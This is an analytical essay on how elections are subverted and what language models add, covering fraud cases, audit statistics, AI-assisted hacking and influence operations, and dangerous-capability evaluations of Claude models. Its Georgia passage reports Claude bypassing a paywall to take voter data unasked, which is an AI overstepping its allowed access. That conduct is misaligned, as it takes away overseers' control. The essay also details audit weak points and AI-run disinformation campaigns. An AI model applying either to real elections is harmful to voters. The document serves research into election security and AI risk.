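Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election by 306 electoral votes to 232. Donald Trump then had to remove at least 37 of Biden's votes to bring him below the 270 needed to win, and no single disputed state had 37. Trump and his allies therefore needed officials in several states, or in Congress, to act for them.

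The House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol counted at least 200 occasions between the election and 6 January 2021 when Trump or his inner circle contacted, pressed or condemned state legislators and election officials to try to reverse results. In Georgia, which Biden had won by 11,779 votes, Trump phoned the secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, and asked him to "find 11,780 votes". Raffensperger refused, and a recording of the call became public the next day. Republican legislative leaders in Michigan and Arizona also refused to help. Of the 62 lawsuits the committee counted, 61 failed.

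After the 2020 election, 84 people in seven states signed certificates presenting themselves as electors for Trump, without the approval of any state government. According to the federal indictment of August 2023, the plan was for Vice President Mike Pence, who presided over the count in Congress, to use these certificates as grounds for rejecting or delaying Biden's votes. Pence declined, and members of Congress then objected to the votes of Arizona and Pennsylvania. An objection needed a majority in both chambers. The Arizona objection received 121 votes in the House and six in the Senate, and the Pennsylvania objection received 138 and seven. Even if both had succeeded, Biden would have kept 275 electoral votes, enough to win.

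Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election had plenty of money. The House January 6 committee found that his campaign and the Republican Party raised about $250 million between the election and 6 January, largely through appeals that alleged fraud, although they spent much less on contesting the result. Trump also had many loyal officials in states such as Oklahoma and Tennessee, but he had already won those states easily. In the states he had narrowly lost, Democrats held some of the important offices and several of the Republicans refused to help.

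Much of the pressure was public, because officials needed a claim of fraud to cite and supporters needed a cause. Trump pleaded not guilty to the federal charges. Prosecutors dropped the case after he won the 2024 election, so no jury has decided whether the plan was a crime.

### Which methods are common, and who uses them

Five cases are too few to show what is typical, but *Choosing from the Menu of Manipulation* (van Ham and Lindberg 2016) used experts' ratings of 1,506 elections held between 1974 and 2012 in 160 countries and other electoral regimes. Of these elections, 55 percent had at least some problems with vote buying. In 49 percent, the body running the election lacked full independence from the government. The government intimidated the opposition in 33 percent, others committed election violence in 20 percent, and parties were banned in 18 percent.

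To explain how a manipulator chooses among these, van Ham and Lindberg weigh gains against costs. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a method is

U = pG − C − v(F + I),

where G is the electoral gain and p the chance of getting it. C is the direct cost of money and organisation, which the manipulator pays whatever happens. F and I are the formal and informal penalties, such as prison and lost legitimacy, and v is how likely the manipulation is to be seen. For example, a free press raises v and an independent judiciary raises F.

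They argue that manipulating institutions such as the election commission brings the largest and surest gain at the lowest direct cost, followed by coercion. Vote buying comes last because it needs cash and a network of brokers, and because people can take the money and vote as they like. Their theory assumes this ranking, and they did not measure it.

Vote buying is the most common method even though it is the least attractive. They argue that rulers turn to it when they lose the cheaper options. As a country becomes more democratic, courts and journalists make it riskier to control the commission or intimidate opponents, while the penalties for buying votes stay relatively mild. They find that vote buying increases in the early stages of democratisation. *Vote Buying Is A Good Sign* reports the same pattern in 285 African elections between 1986 and 2012.

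The theory fits Moscow and Moldova well. In Moscow the ruling party controlled the commissions, so it didn't need to pay individual voters. Shor's network had to pay them because it didn't control any of the institutions that ran Moldova's vote. Opposition parties usually lack that control too, so van Ham and Lindberg expect them to manipulate less. Their data can't confirm this, because the experts' ratings for most methods don't identify who used them.

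In *Violence, bribery, and fraud*, Collier and Vicente use a mathematical model of African elections to predict that a weak challenger will turn to violence and a weak incumbent to repression, while a stronger incumbent facing local competition will prefer bribery or ballot fraud. Several researchers, including Birch, have found that manipulation is more widespread where poverty and inequality are high. Birch has also linked it to majoritarian electoral systems, where there is more to gain from cheating because the winner takes more.

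### Why incumbents cheat by more than they need

Many rulers manipulate elections even when they are safely ahead. In *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections*, Simpser documents widespread manipulation that was both blatant and far greater than victory required. He argues that it conveys strength. A huge margin leads citizens, officials, rival politicians, unions and businesses to believe that the ruler is firmly in control, so opposition voters stay at home, donors avoid the challenger and civil servants do as they are told. This helps the ruler at the next election and also while governing.

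In the abstract of an earlier paper, quoted in The Dish's *Rigging The Vote* (2010), Simpser says that manipulation adds votes directly and also changes what people expect, which affects who takes part in politics. The second effect gives a ruler a reason to cheat even in an election that is already won.

Putin may not have needed fraud to win the Russian presidential election of 2012. His official share was 63.6 percent, and FREE Policy Briefs reports that independent observers' estimates ranged from 49 to 57 percent. Over most of that range, he would have had the majority he needed to win in the first round.

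A large margin doesn't prove that a ruler meant to send a signal, however. *Deliver the Vote! Micromotives and Macrobehavior in Electoral Fraud* argues that most fraud is the work of many local operatives whose incentives differ from the ruler's. They tend to do what the others do, and so produce either too much fraud or too little for the ruler's purposes. If so, it may be that nobody at the top chose the final margin. Both explanations can be true, since a ruler may benefit from an impression of strength that local officials created for their own reasons.

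Visible cheating also risks losing supporters. Reuter and Szakonyi (2020), in *Electoral Manipulation and Regime Support*, ran a survey experiment after Russia's 2016 elections and found that voters withdrew support from ruling-party candidates who committed fraud. The effect was especially large among the regime's strongest supporters, who were more likely to have believed that the elections were fair. So the same fraud may both discourage opponents and alienate loyal voters.

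If Simpser is right, the value of an attempt to steal or buy an election goes beyond the votes it gains. It also impresses civil servants and rivals by showing that thousands of officials obeyed the ruler, and a ruler can show this only by actually having their obedience. A flood of easily made online posts would be weak evidence of the same power, since people with no officials behind them could produce it too.

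### The resources compared

This record over-represents failed and detected attempts, at least among the cases from democracies. A successful fraud that nobody noticed leaves no court order or police estimate. Such frauds may have used fewer people and less money than the ones investigators caught, so the known cases could overstate what an attempt requires. Dowless, for example, had already run an absentee programme in 2016 and would probably have remained obscure if the 2018 race had not been so close. Authorities must also be willing to act on what they find, as they were in North Carolina and in Romania, where the constitutional court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election. The bias is weaker in Russia, since fraud can be both well documented and successful when the perpetrators control the institutions that would punish it.

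The figures below use different units, because few sources count both the votes changed and the people who changed them. They are better for comparing scale than for precise calculation.

| Method and case | Votes per person involved | Money | Official access | Secrecy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting absentee ballots, North Carolina 2018 | Probably at most 250 request forms; votes changed unknown | $83,694 for the general election, including some ordinary campaign work | None essential; access to voters' homes | High, since exposure led to a new election and charges |
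| Ballot fraud at polling stations, Moscow 2011 | About 200 to 345 per station; number of participants unknown | Unknown | Control of many polling-station commissions | Moderate, since exposure brought protests but left the result standing |
| Changing totals above the polling station, St Petersburg 2012 | Unknown, but probably much higher than at polling stations | Unknown | Control of territorial commissions | Low while courts and police don't act; otherwise high |
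| Paying voters, Moldova 2024 | At most one per voter paid; number of organisers unknown | $39 million, or about $283 per identified recipient | None essential | High, but very hard to maintain with 138,000 recipients |
| Pressure from employers, Russia | Unknown | Unknown, but probably low | Control over jobs instead of over the count | Low, since the employees already know |
| Overturning a declared result, US 2020 | None achieved; 11,780 sought from one official | Unknown; fundraising far exceeded spending on the effort | Very high: state officials, the vice president and majorities in Congress | Low for the public claims; officials needed a legal pretext |

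## Knowledge: election rules, local detail and computer intrusion

Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to have held back any of the attempts described so far. Dowless had run absentee programmes before, Moscow's polling-station commissions administered the vote they falsified, and Trump had lawyers advising him. But these cases are a poor guide to how much knowledge matters, because people who didn't know where to start, and whom a language model might help, would never have got far enough to be investigated.

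People trying to subvert an election would need to know its rules, details about the place and its voters, and, for some methods, how to break into computers.

### Rules and procedure

Anyone planning to interfere with an election needs to know details such as when absentee ballots are due, who must witness them and which body certifies the count. Most of this is in statutes, handbooks and election offices' websites, and officials and party workers know it from their jobs. Mainly foreigners and novices lack this knowledge, and they could learn much of it in a few days of reading.

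Models can now answer most questions about voting rules too. Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton University, tested chatbots and AI search summaries on when, where and how to vote and who can vote. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that the answers were accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time, though some models refused to answer. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

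A stricter audit produced lower scores. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten US states, in both English and Spanish. They found 71 percent of the English answers accurate and complete, and 55 percent of the Spanish ones. The best model in English, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 89 percent. The worst, Meta's Muse Spark, scored 61 percent and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

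Much of the gap between the two audits probably comes from how strictly they marked answers. Only 12 percent of the English answers in the stricter audit were outdated or wrong. Another 16 percent had the main point right but left out something, such as a deadline, that could make a voter lose their vote. Counting those answers as correct would raise the English score to about 88 percent. De la Fuente and colleagues also chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which makes questions about them harder for a model to answer.

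These scores are far better than those of early 2024, when testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* judged more than 60 percent of the answers from three of the five models inaccurate. Other recent tests had worse results. Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36 percent of chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), though its questions were about the news, not specifically about how to vote. States United Democracy Center (2026) tested nearly 1,000 answers and found that chatbots directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

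All of these audits used questions a voter would ask, so they measure only indirectly how well a model could brief someone planning fraud. They suggest that such a person would have to check the answers. If a plan rests on 20 facts and each has a 92 to 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 19 to 36 percent, assuming the errors are independent. Checking means going to the official sources, which the planner could have used without a model, so the model saves only some reading time.

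Obscure legal arguments are a possible exception, since lawyers are expensive and a model can draft a memo in minutes. But the people best placed to use such arguments can usually afford lawyers. Trump's allies already had a theory of how Pence could reject electoral votes, and a better memo would have helped them only if it had persuaded him.

### Local detail

A resident knows the language, what people are angry about and which districts are closely contested. An outsider has to learn all this or hire someone who knows it, so a model helps the outsider more.

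Language models help most clearly with writing that sounds local. Anthropic found that LKM, the French agency with about 70 fake news sites, had Claude rewrite the same story in opposite ideological directions for different national audiences. In another case, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to turn talking points into scripts and posts for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Most of the content looked as if an ordinary local journalist had written it.

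That operator lived in the country's capital, however, and the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had founded the station in 2017. The operation already had local staff, so we can't tell how much of its local knowledge came from the model. An operator with no one in the country would gain more from the same help, but would also be less able to spot mistakes. Mistakes may be more likely in some languages. Both audits found weaker answers in Spanish, and De la Fuente and colleagues expect similar gaps in other languages, although Greene found no such fall in Chinese.

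Data about constituencies is often easy to get without a model. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that Claude had collected voting data from the state of Georgia without anyone asking it to. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reports that the model got past a paywall to reach the data while working on an internal statistics project. Claude took only aggregate counts and did not enter the registration system. Georgia officials told Wickert and Groves (2026) that there had been no breach and that anyone in the country could obtain the same information (*Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data*).

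The incident matters more as evidence about controlling AI agents than about elections, because a foreign strategist could already have paid the fee. A model adds analysis, such as sorting thousands of precincts by margin and turnout, which a campaign would otherwise give to a junior analyst.

Some of the most useful local detail is never written down, so a model can't learn it from text. Dowless's workers knew which neighbours would open the door to them, and a village broker knows who owes whom a favour. Even a complete list of trusting neighbours would be of little use to a stranger, because the neighbours trust the broker personally.

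### Computer intrusion

Breaking into a well-run computer network used to take rare skills, which governments and criminal groups could afford to hire. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI had largely closed the gap between these groups and individuals. It said that a lone hacktivist (a hacker with political motives), several criminals and a suspected Russian espionage operator had each used Claude to attack many victims. It estimated that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

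The attacks relied largely on familiar methods, but the model did work that had previously needed a team. People still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen material. Anthropic distinguishes how independently a model works from how much harm results, and notes that a human directed every step of some of the most serious break-ins.

The hacktivist's campaign is the closest of these cases to an election. In the spring of 2026, this French-speaking hacker targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of them. The stolen data included party donor and membership records and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. The hacker took about 140,000 records, some of which listed people's political opinions, from a platform that campaigns use to manage their work. The hacker then published a tool for searching by name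 for people affiliated with the targeted political movement.

This could do real harm to a party, since members may resign and donors may stop giving once strangers can look them up. But nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the hacker altered a voter roll or a count. Like the others in Anthropic's report, the case lacks a baseline. On the other hand, Anthropic found no such hacking with its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards. The recorded cases may therefore understate what someone could do with unrestricted access to the best systems.

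Someone using Claude may already have breached an election authority. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes research by Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, on a month of attacks that began in December 2025. Gambit found that an unknown person had used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican agencies, including voter records, and that the national electoral institute was among those breached. The institute said it had found no breach. SOCRadar, a security company, says the attacker took 13,800 voter-card records from the institute and estimates that tens of millions were accessible.

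Gambit released its research as it announced $61 million in funding, and the institute has reasons to deny a breach, so neither is a disinterested source. Even by Gambit's account, the hacker seemed to be after government employees' identities. Stolen voter records can expose people to fraud and harassment, but stealing them does not change vote counts.

American election bodies also came under attack in 2026. Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said in NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled* that hackers tried to get into the state's election files every day. Open Magazine's *Cyberattack Disrupts US Campaign Finance Filings Days Before Midterms* (2026) reports that an attempted breach led the Federal Election Commission to take its filing system offline shortly before the November midterms, which delayed disclosures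 of campaign spending. The commission regulates campaign money and doesn't count votes.

On Election Day, a state election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services and five spikes in traffic to the page that helps voters find ballot drop boxes (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*). Another DiMolfetta article from that day, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (2026), described a bomb threat that briefly moved voting outdoors at one Ohio polling place. The failed hacking attempts don't show whether the attackers had help from AI.

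In April, before the midterms, the Brennan Center's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026) considered what Anthropic's Mythos model might mean for elections. Anthropic was then withholding the model from the public because of its ability to find software flaws. The Brennan Center, which researches voting and democracy, argued that AI-assisted attacks differ from earlier ones "in degree — not in kind", and that existing defences therefore still work.

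That is right about the defences, but a difference in degree can matter when there are thousands of election offices and their quality varies widely. One criminal in Anthropic's report attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, adapting the same method to each. A small county that was once not worth a skilled hacker's time may now be a target. The same kind of model can also find flaws for defenders to fix. The Brennan Center urged Anthropic to extend its early-access programme for critical software to the software that elections depend on.

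### From reaching a system to changing a result

Copying a voter roll gives an intruder information about voters but doesn't stop any of them from voting. To change the result, an intruder has to keep people from voting, change how they vote or falsify the count, and the damage has to go uncorrected until the result is certified. How hard this is depends on the system.

| System | What an intruder could do | What limits the damage |
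|---|---|---|
| Voter registration database | Steal, change or delete entries | Backups, monitoring, paper copies of the roll and provisional ballots |
| Results website | Show false totals or take the site down | Officials certify the result from separate records |
| Campaign or party email | Steal and publish messages | No check in the count; votes change only if voters react |
| Machine that counts paper ballots | Report a false total | Reconciliation, audits and hand counts |
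| Paperless voting machine | Report a false total | No independent record of each vote |

Altering a voter registration database is more serious than stealing its data, because it can cause queues and lead polling places to turn away legitimate voters. The Brennan Center reports that most American states now require extra login checks for these databases, monitor their networks and keep regular backups. States also require backup plans for polling places, such as paper lists of voters. In federal elections, an American whose name is missing from the list can cast a provisional ballot, which officials count after confirming the person is eligible. These measures work less well if many names disappear at once, because long queues drive people away.

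Paper records are the main protection for the vote count. In 2016, a quarter of American voters used machines that left no paper record. By 2026, nearly every vote had one, which officials can review by hand if they suspect an attack.

Officials first reconcile the numbers by comparing how many people signed in to vote, how many ballots are in the box and how many votes the machine reports. If 812 people signed in and the machine reports 872 votes, something has gone wrong. But reconciliation doesn't catch software that reports the right number of votes and gives some of them to the wrong candidate. Someone has to look at the ballots to catch that.

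### How a risk-limiting audit works

Checking a well-designed sample of ballots by hand can often confirm who won an election without a full hand count, which is slow. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes a method for checking that the equipment and procedures found the real winner. The "risk limit" is the largest chance that the audit will leave a wrong outcome uncorrected. With a limit of 5 percent, a wrong outcome has at least a 95 percent chance of triggering a full hand count that corrects it.

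Suppose a town casts 50,000 votes and its machines report that candidate A beat candidate B by 55 percent to 45. The auditors draw paper ballots at random and keep a score, which starts at 1. Each ballot for A multiplies the score by 1.1, A's reported share divided by the 50 percent A would have in a tie. Each ballot for B multiplies it by 0.9, B's reported share divided by the same 50 percent. The auditors accept the result when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit of 0.05.

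If the machines were right, 600 ballots might split 330 to 270. The score is then 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰, or about 20.2, so the auditors stop.

Now suppose that an intruder's software had moved 3,500 votes from B to A, and B had really won by 52 percent to 48. A typical sample of 600 ballots would have 288 for A and 312 for B, which gives a score of about 0.004. The auditors would keep drawing ballots and eventually count them all, unless a sample that happens to favor A pushed the score to 20. The chance of that is at most 5 percent, however skilled the intruder is, because the software can't change ballots that are already in the box.

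The method in this example is called BRAVO. Rivest (2015), in *DiffSum*, gives an estimate of how many ballots it needs on average when the reported result is right:

n ≈ 2 ln(1/α) ÷ m²,

where α is the risk limit and m is the margin as a fraction of the votes. With a 5 percent limit, a 10-point margin takes about 600 ballots, and a 5-point margin about 2,400. A 1-point margin takes about 60,000, more than the town's whole vote, so the auditors may as well count everything. The size of the electorate hardly matters otherwise. A state with five million votes and a 10-point margin would also need about 600 ballots.

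Auditors need to draw many more ballots when the margin is small. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) lists sample sizes for the 2016 presidential results if auditors draw ballots in a large round, which takes more ballots than checking the score after each one. Auditors using the BRAVO method would need to draw 5,266 ballots for Georgia's 5.3-point margin and 96,608 for Florida's 1.2-point margin. The ATHENA method cuts both numbers by about half.

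Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* that sampling just 1 percent of ballots would have had at least a 99 percent chance of confirming the 2016 outcome in 42 states, if the reported margins were correct.

Comparison audits suit close races better than ballot-polling audits do. In a comparison audit, officials check the paper ballots against the machine's record of how it read them. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) explains that the work grows roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the margin, instead of 1/m² as in a ballot-polling audit. If the margin is a tenth as large, a comparison audit takes about 10 times as much work, and a ballot-polling audit about 100 times as much. But officials can compare single ballots only if the voting system keeps a record that links each one to the machine's reading of it.

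### Where the protection fails

An audit is only as reliable as the paper ballots it samples. Verified Voting (2020), an American organisation that promotes secure elections, says audits require ballots that voters can check, reliable records of where the ballots are, strict accounting for them and a process the public can observe. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) shows that common audits lose their guarantee if the recorded size of each batch of ballots is wrong by about as much as the margin.

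For example, suppose one batch holds 49 ballots for W and another holds 51 for L, so L has won. If the records swap the two sizes, auditors who choose batches in proportion to their recorded size will draw a ballot for W 51 percent of the time, so the sample favours W even though every ballot in it is genuine.

A more basic limit is that the audit only checks the count against the ballots in the box. Where officials stuff the box, as in Moscow in 2011, a perfect audit would confirm the false result. An audit of the count in North Carolina in 2018 would have missed forged or coerced absentee ballots, since the machines counted those correctly. Checking the sign-in lists and who had custody of the ballots can catch some of this, but it helps only if someone with authority acts on the findings. In St Petersburg, nobody with authority acted on the signed counts.

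A small number of American voters still use paperless machines, which have none of this protection. Internet voting also lacks it unless it produces a paper ballot that the voter can check. In 2017, *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* listed resolving disputes without paper as an open problem. Places that keep paper but don't routinely compare it with the count could detect a false total only if someone asks for a recount or investigates.

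### Federal support for US election offices

American election offices built many of these defences with federal help. The Brennan Center reports that the federal government provided over $1 billion for election technology between 2018 and 2024, along with free security assessments and scans for weaknesses. Much of that support came through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The second Trump administration then withdrew much of this support.

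The effects of the cuts were visible by November 2025, when CISA was largely absent from several states' elections (OPB, *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections*, 2025). Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, said he didn't know whether states could rely on CISA's services in 2026. At a hearing in April 2026, officials from Michigan and Georgia warned that the cuts had strained relationships and could leave local offices far less prepared (Nextgov/FCW, *Federal drawdown of election support ‘destroyed’ ongoing relationships, experts say*, 2026). One of CISA's first broad outreach efforts was a call with state officials 85 days before the midterms (Landers and Adams, *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*).

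A lack of money is part of the problem. NPR's *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that two senior Democrats complained in September about gaps in funding for the centre that had given election offices free threat intelligence. *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (Johnson, 2026) describes states setting up substitutes. But in the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 75 percent of local election officials said their state or local government had provided no extra resources to make up for the federal cuts.

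Trust may take longer to restore than funding. Local officials across the political spectrum told NPR that they were avoiding sharing voter data or security information with the federal government, in case it used the information against them. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had voted against certifying the 2020 result as a member of Congress. Matt Crane, a former Republican county clerk who now runs a professional organisation for local election officials, said he was "actively discouraging" such sharing. *Election Officials Fear Trump Has Compromised Cybersecurity Agency* (Mannix, 2026) and *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported similar strains in October.

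Some officials don't share this worry. Hoskins told NOTUS that he had "the utmost confidence" in the administration, and Georgia's Brad Raffensperger said his state was ready. States also have more capacity of their own than they did ten years ago, partly because of a separate $1 billion grant programme that began in 2021.

The cuts do most damage to warning and recovery. Paper ballots work as well as before, but a county that doesn't hear about an attack on its neighbour may leave the same flaw unfixed. Small offices are the most exposed because they have few technical staff. They would also struggle to defend themselves with AI, since even officials who have access to it often lack the skills or time to use it well, according to Bode and Groome. The midterms passed without reports of a successful attack on the count, but one such election is weak evidence that the cuts are harmless.

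### Does more expertise make elections easier to subvert?

A common argument holds that models supply expertise and therefore make elections easier to subvert. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. Some people who want to subvert an election lack expertise.
2. A model supplies it better or more cheaply than the alternatives.
3. The lack of expertise is what holds those people back.
4. Applying the expertise is enough to change the result.

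The first premise holds for all three kinds of knowledge, but for different people in each case. Novices and foreigners may not know the rules, outsiders lack local detail, and hardly anyone could break into a secure network unaided. The second premise is weak for rules, because official sources are free and more reliable. It is stronger for local detail that someone has written down, particularly if an operation would otherwise have to hire writers in several languages. It is strongest for intrusion, where Anthropic's cases suggest that a model can replace much of a skilled team.

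The third premise fails for election rules in every documented case. Shor's network knew how voting worked in Moldova but lacked enough voters who would do as they were told. A lack of local detail can hold back a foreign operation at first, but once its writing sounds native, it still has to find readers. By contrast, a lack of intrusion skill probably did keep many individuals from attacking parties and election offices, and a model removes that obstacle for them.

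Getting past one obstacle doesn't mean finishing. In the biology trial, novices with models got further but completed the work no more often. The argument about intrusion usually fails at the fourth premise, because a hacker who reaches a counting machine still has to get past the paper records of the votes, and greater hacking skill doesn't help against a sound audit of those records.

Of these kinds of knowledge, only expertise in computer intrusion could let a model change who wins, and only where nobody can or will check the count, either because the machines leave no paper record or because officials ignore a mismatch between the paper and the reported result. Officials willing to ignore a mismatch could usually falsify the count themselves, so a ruler who controls them gains little from a hacker. The clearest case is therefore paperless voting run by honest officials. Parties and campaigns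 face a different and much more common danger from intrusion, the theft of their emails or the publication of their membership lists, which nothing like an audit can undo.

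## Organising the work: planning, writing and running an operation

Any attempt to subvert an election involves some office work. Someone has to plan it, divide up the tasks, write and translate material, keep a schedule and manage staff. Language models are good at most of this, so they could save some labour in almost any scheme, and more in schemes where office work is a larger share of the total.

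Suppose that office work makes up a share s of an operation's labour, and that a model makes it k times as fast. The operation then needs

(1 − s) + s ÷ k

of the labour it needed before. Dowless's workers in North Carolina spent much of their time at voters' doors. If office work was a tenth of the total, a model that made it ten times as fast would cut the scheme's labour by 9 percent. In a network of fake news sites, where office work might be nine-tenths of the total, the same model would cut labour by 81 percent. Both shares are guesses, but the gap between them is realistic. Models save far more labour in online influence operations than in schemes that depend on visiting voters or stuffing ballot boxes.

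### Writing

In 2024, models could already write the content for an influence operation. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* tested 13 models with DisElect, which contains 2,200 malicious and 50 harmless requests set in the UK. Most models broadly complied with the malicious requests, and the few that refused them also refused harmless requests about elections. In experiments with 2,340 people, almost all the models released since 2022 produced text that participants failed to distinguish from human writing more than half the time.

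The models that study tested are long out of date, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It also couldn't show what a real operation would do with the text. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack and co-authors, comes closer to showing this by following a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it began using AI. After the change, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

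The site published more and covered more topics with no apparent loss of quality, as one would expect if a model had taken over work from staff. But Wack and co-authors had no similar site without AI to compare it with, so new funding or new instructions could explain part of the growth. The site was also already running before it had AI, though a shortage of writers had limited its output.

### Managing data, software and staff

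By 2026, people running influence operations were using models for much more than writing. Anthropic found that operators had asked Claude for manuals, employment contracts, databases of targets and systems for scoring staff.

One was a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. The operators used Claude to build a system that drew on census data, electoral data and millions of voter records to target voters in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. It concentrated on race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive subjects. The operators also used Claude to help build the software that ran about a thousand fake accounts on X, to rewrite articles for a fake news site, and to work on dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician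 and civil-society groups.

Without a model, this would have taken programmers, data analysts and editors, so the saving in labour was probably large. The results are much less impressive. The company sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one, or that the content spread to real communities. The operators' dashboard showed figures in the millions for a senior official's account, but these are weak evidence of how many Malaysians saw anything, because the same software let the operators choose how many artificial views an account should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime minister.

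The other operation was the pro-Russian radio work in the Central African Republic, where the operator used Claude to manage staff as well as to write. According to Anthropic, Claude produced job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal process, and contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operator then scored employees' articles against set criteria and asked Claude which employees to keep and which to fire. Claude refused when the operator asked it to name real people as militants to provoke security forces to act against them.

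This made staff easier to manage, but the operation still needed them. A contract that demands loyalty doesn't make staff loyal, and an ordinary manager could have drawn up the same documents in a few days. Although the Malaysian platform had automated far more of its work, the radio operation reached many more people because it had an FM station. Anthropic placed the radio operation in Category Four of the six-category Breakout Scale and the Malaysian platform in Category Two.

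Models may also reduce the need for colleagues to coordinate. Anthropic found that people in some operations worked from shared files that gave the model its doctrine, approved sources and style, so those producing the content never had to coordinate with or even know one another. This could lower costs and also help keep an operation secret, because workers who have never met have less to tell investigators. In North Carolina, investigators learned how Dowless's scheme worked partly because several of his workers described it.

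### Can a model run a campaign by itself?

People directed all of these operations, even where daily production was largely automated. In early 2026 Anthropic began testing whether a model could run an influence campaign from start to finish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes two scenarios. In the voter-suppression scenario, a user tells the model to run a fake grassroots campaign that lowers turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the polarisation scenario, the model must identify divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages suited to each group's culture.

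The model used the tools of simulated social media platforms, where it faced moderation and opposition to its messages. Each scenario had 70 success criteria, and the score was the average share that the model met. To measure what the model could do rather than what it would agree to do, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, which had less training to refuse harmful requests.

The helpful-only Mythos Preview met 59.5 percent of the 70 criteria for voter suppression and 42.1 percent of the 70 for polarisation. The fully trained version scored near zero because it generally refused to start. Anthropic concluded that even the helpful-only version needed substantial human direction for most operational steps and could not effectively manage a network of personas or coordinate content delivery on its own. Outside evaluators got similar results.

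The steps in a campaign depend on one another, so a score of 59.5 percent doesn't mean that the model did 59.5 percent of a useful campaign. A thousand well-written posts are useless if the accounts meant to post them have stopped working. But a human who supplied the missing steps might have needed to do only a fraction of the work.

Anthropic later replaced the test with a harder one, which it used for Claude Opus 5 and then for Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the two scenarios stayed the same, but the model now had to run a campaign over several simulated weeks. The environment banned accounts and limited how fast they could act, to test whether the model could adapt. Each model attempted each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty, which differed in the number of personas, the platforms and the length of the campaign. The reported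 score, out of 32, is the median of the eight attempts at the hardest level.

| Model (helpful-only version) | Test and scoring | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026, average share of 70 criteria | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | April 2026, average share of 70 criteria | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026, average share of 70 criteria | 59.5% | 42.1% |
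| Sonnet 5 | September 2026, median points out of 32 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Mythos 5 | September 2026, median points out of 32 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | September 2026, median points out of 32 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026, median points out of 32 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

In the September test, Mythos 5.1 earned 92 percent of the available points for voter suppression and 89 percent for polarisation. It beat Mythos 5 on the same test by at least 5 points in both scenarios. These scores can't be compared with the April percentages because the tasks and the scoring both changed.

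Anthropic compares these scores with two thresholds. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10 percent human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust, and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

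Mythos 5.1's scores fell within the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive for two reasons. The test appeared to be saturated, meaning the model scored at or near the highest level it could measure. Claude also simulated the campaign's targets, so the test couldn't show whether real people would trust the model or keep their new beliefs.

Both are good reasons to withhold judgement about Tier 2 as a whole, but they don't weaken the evidence about office work much. A model doesn't need real voters to show that it can plan a campaign, assign posts to accounts and revise the schedule when some accounts disappear. If anything, saturation means the test may understate how well the model does these things. The simulated platforms are a more serious reason for doubt, because real platforms employ investigators who change their methods when they discover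 a new kind of operation. A model that copes with scripted bans might cope less well with these investigators.

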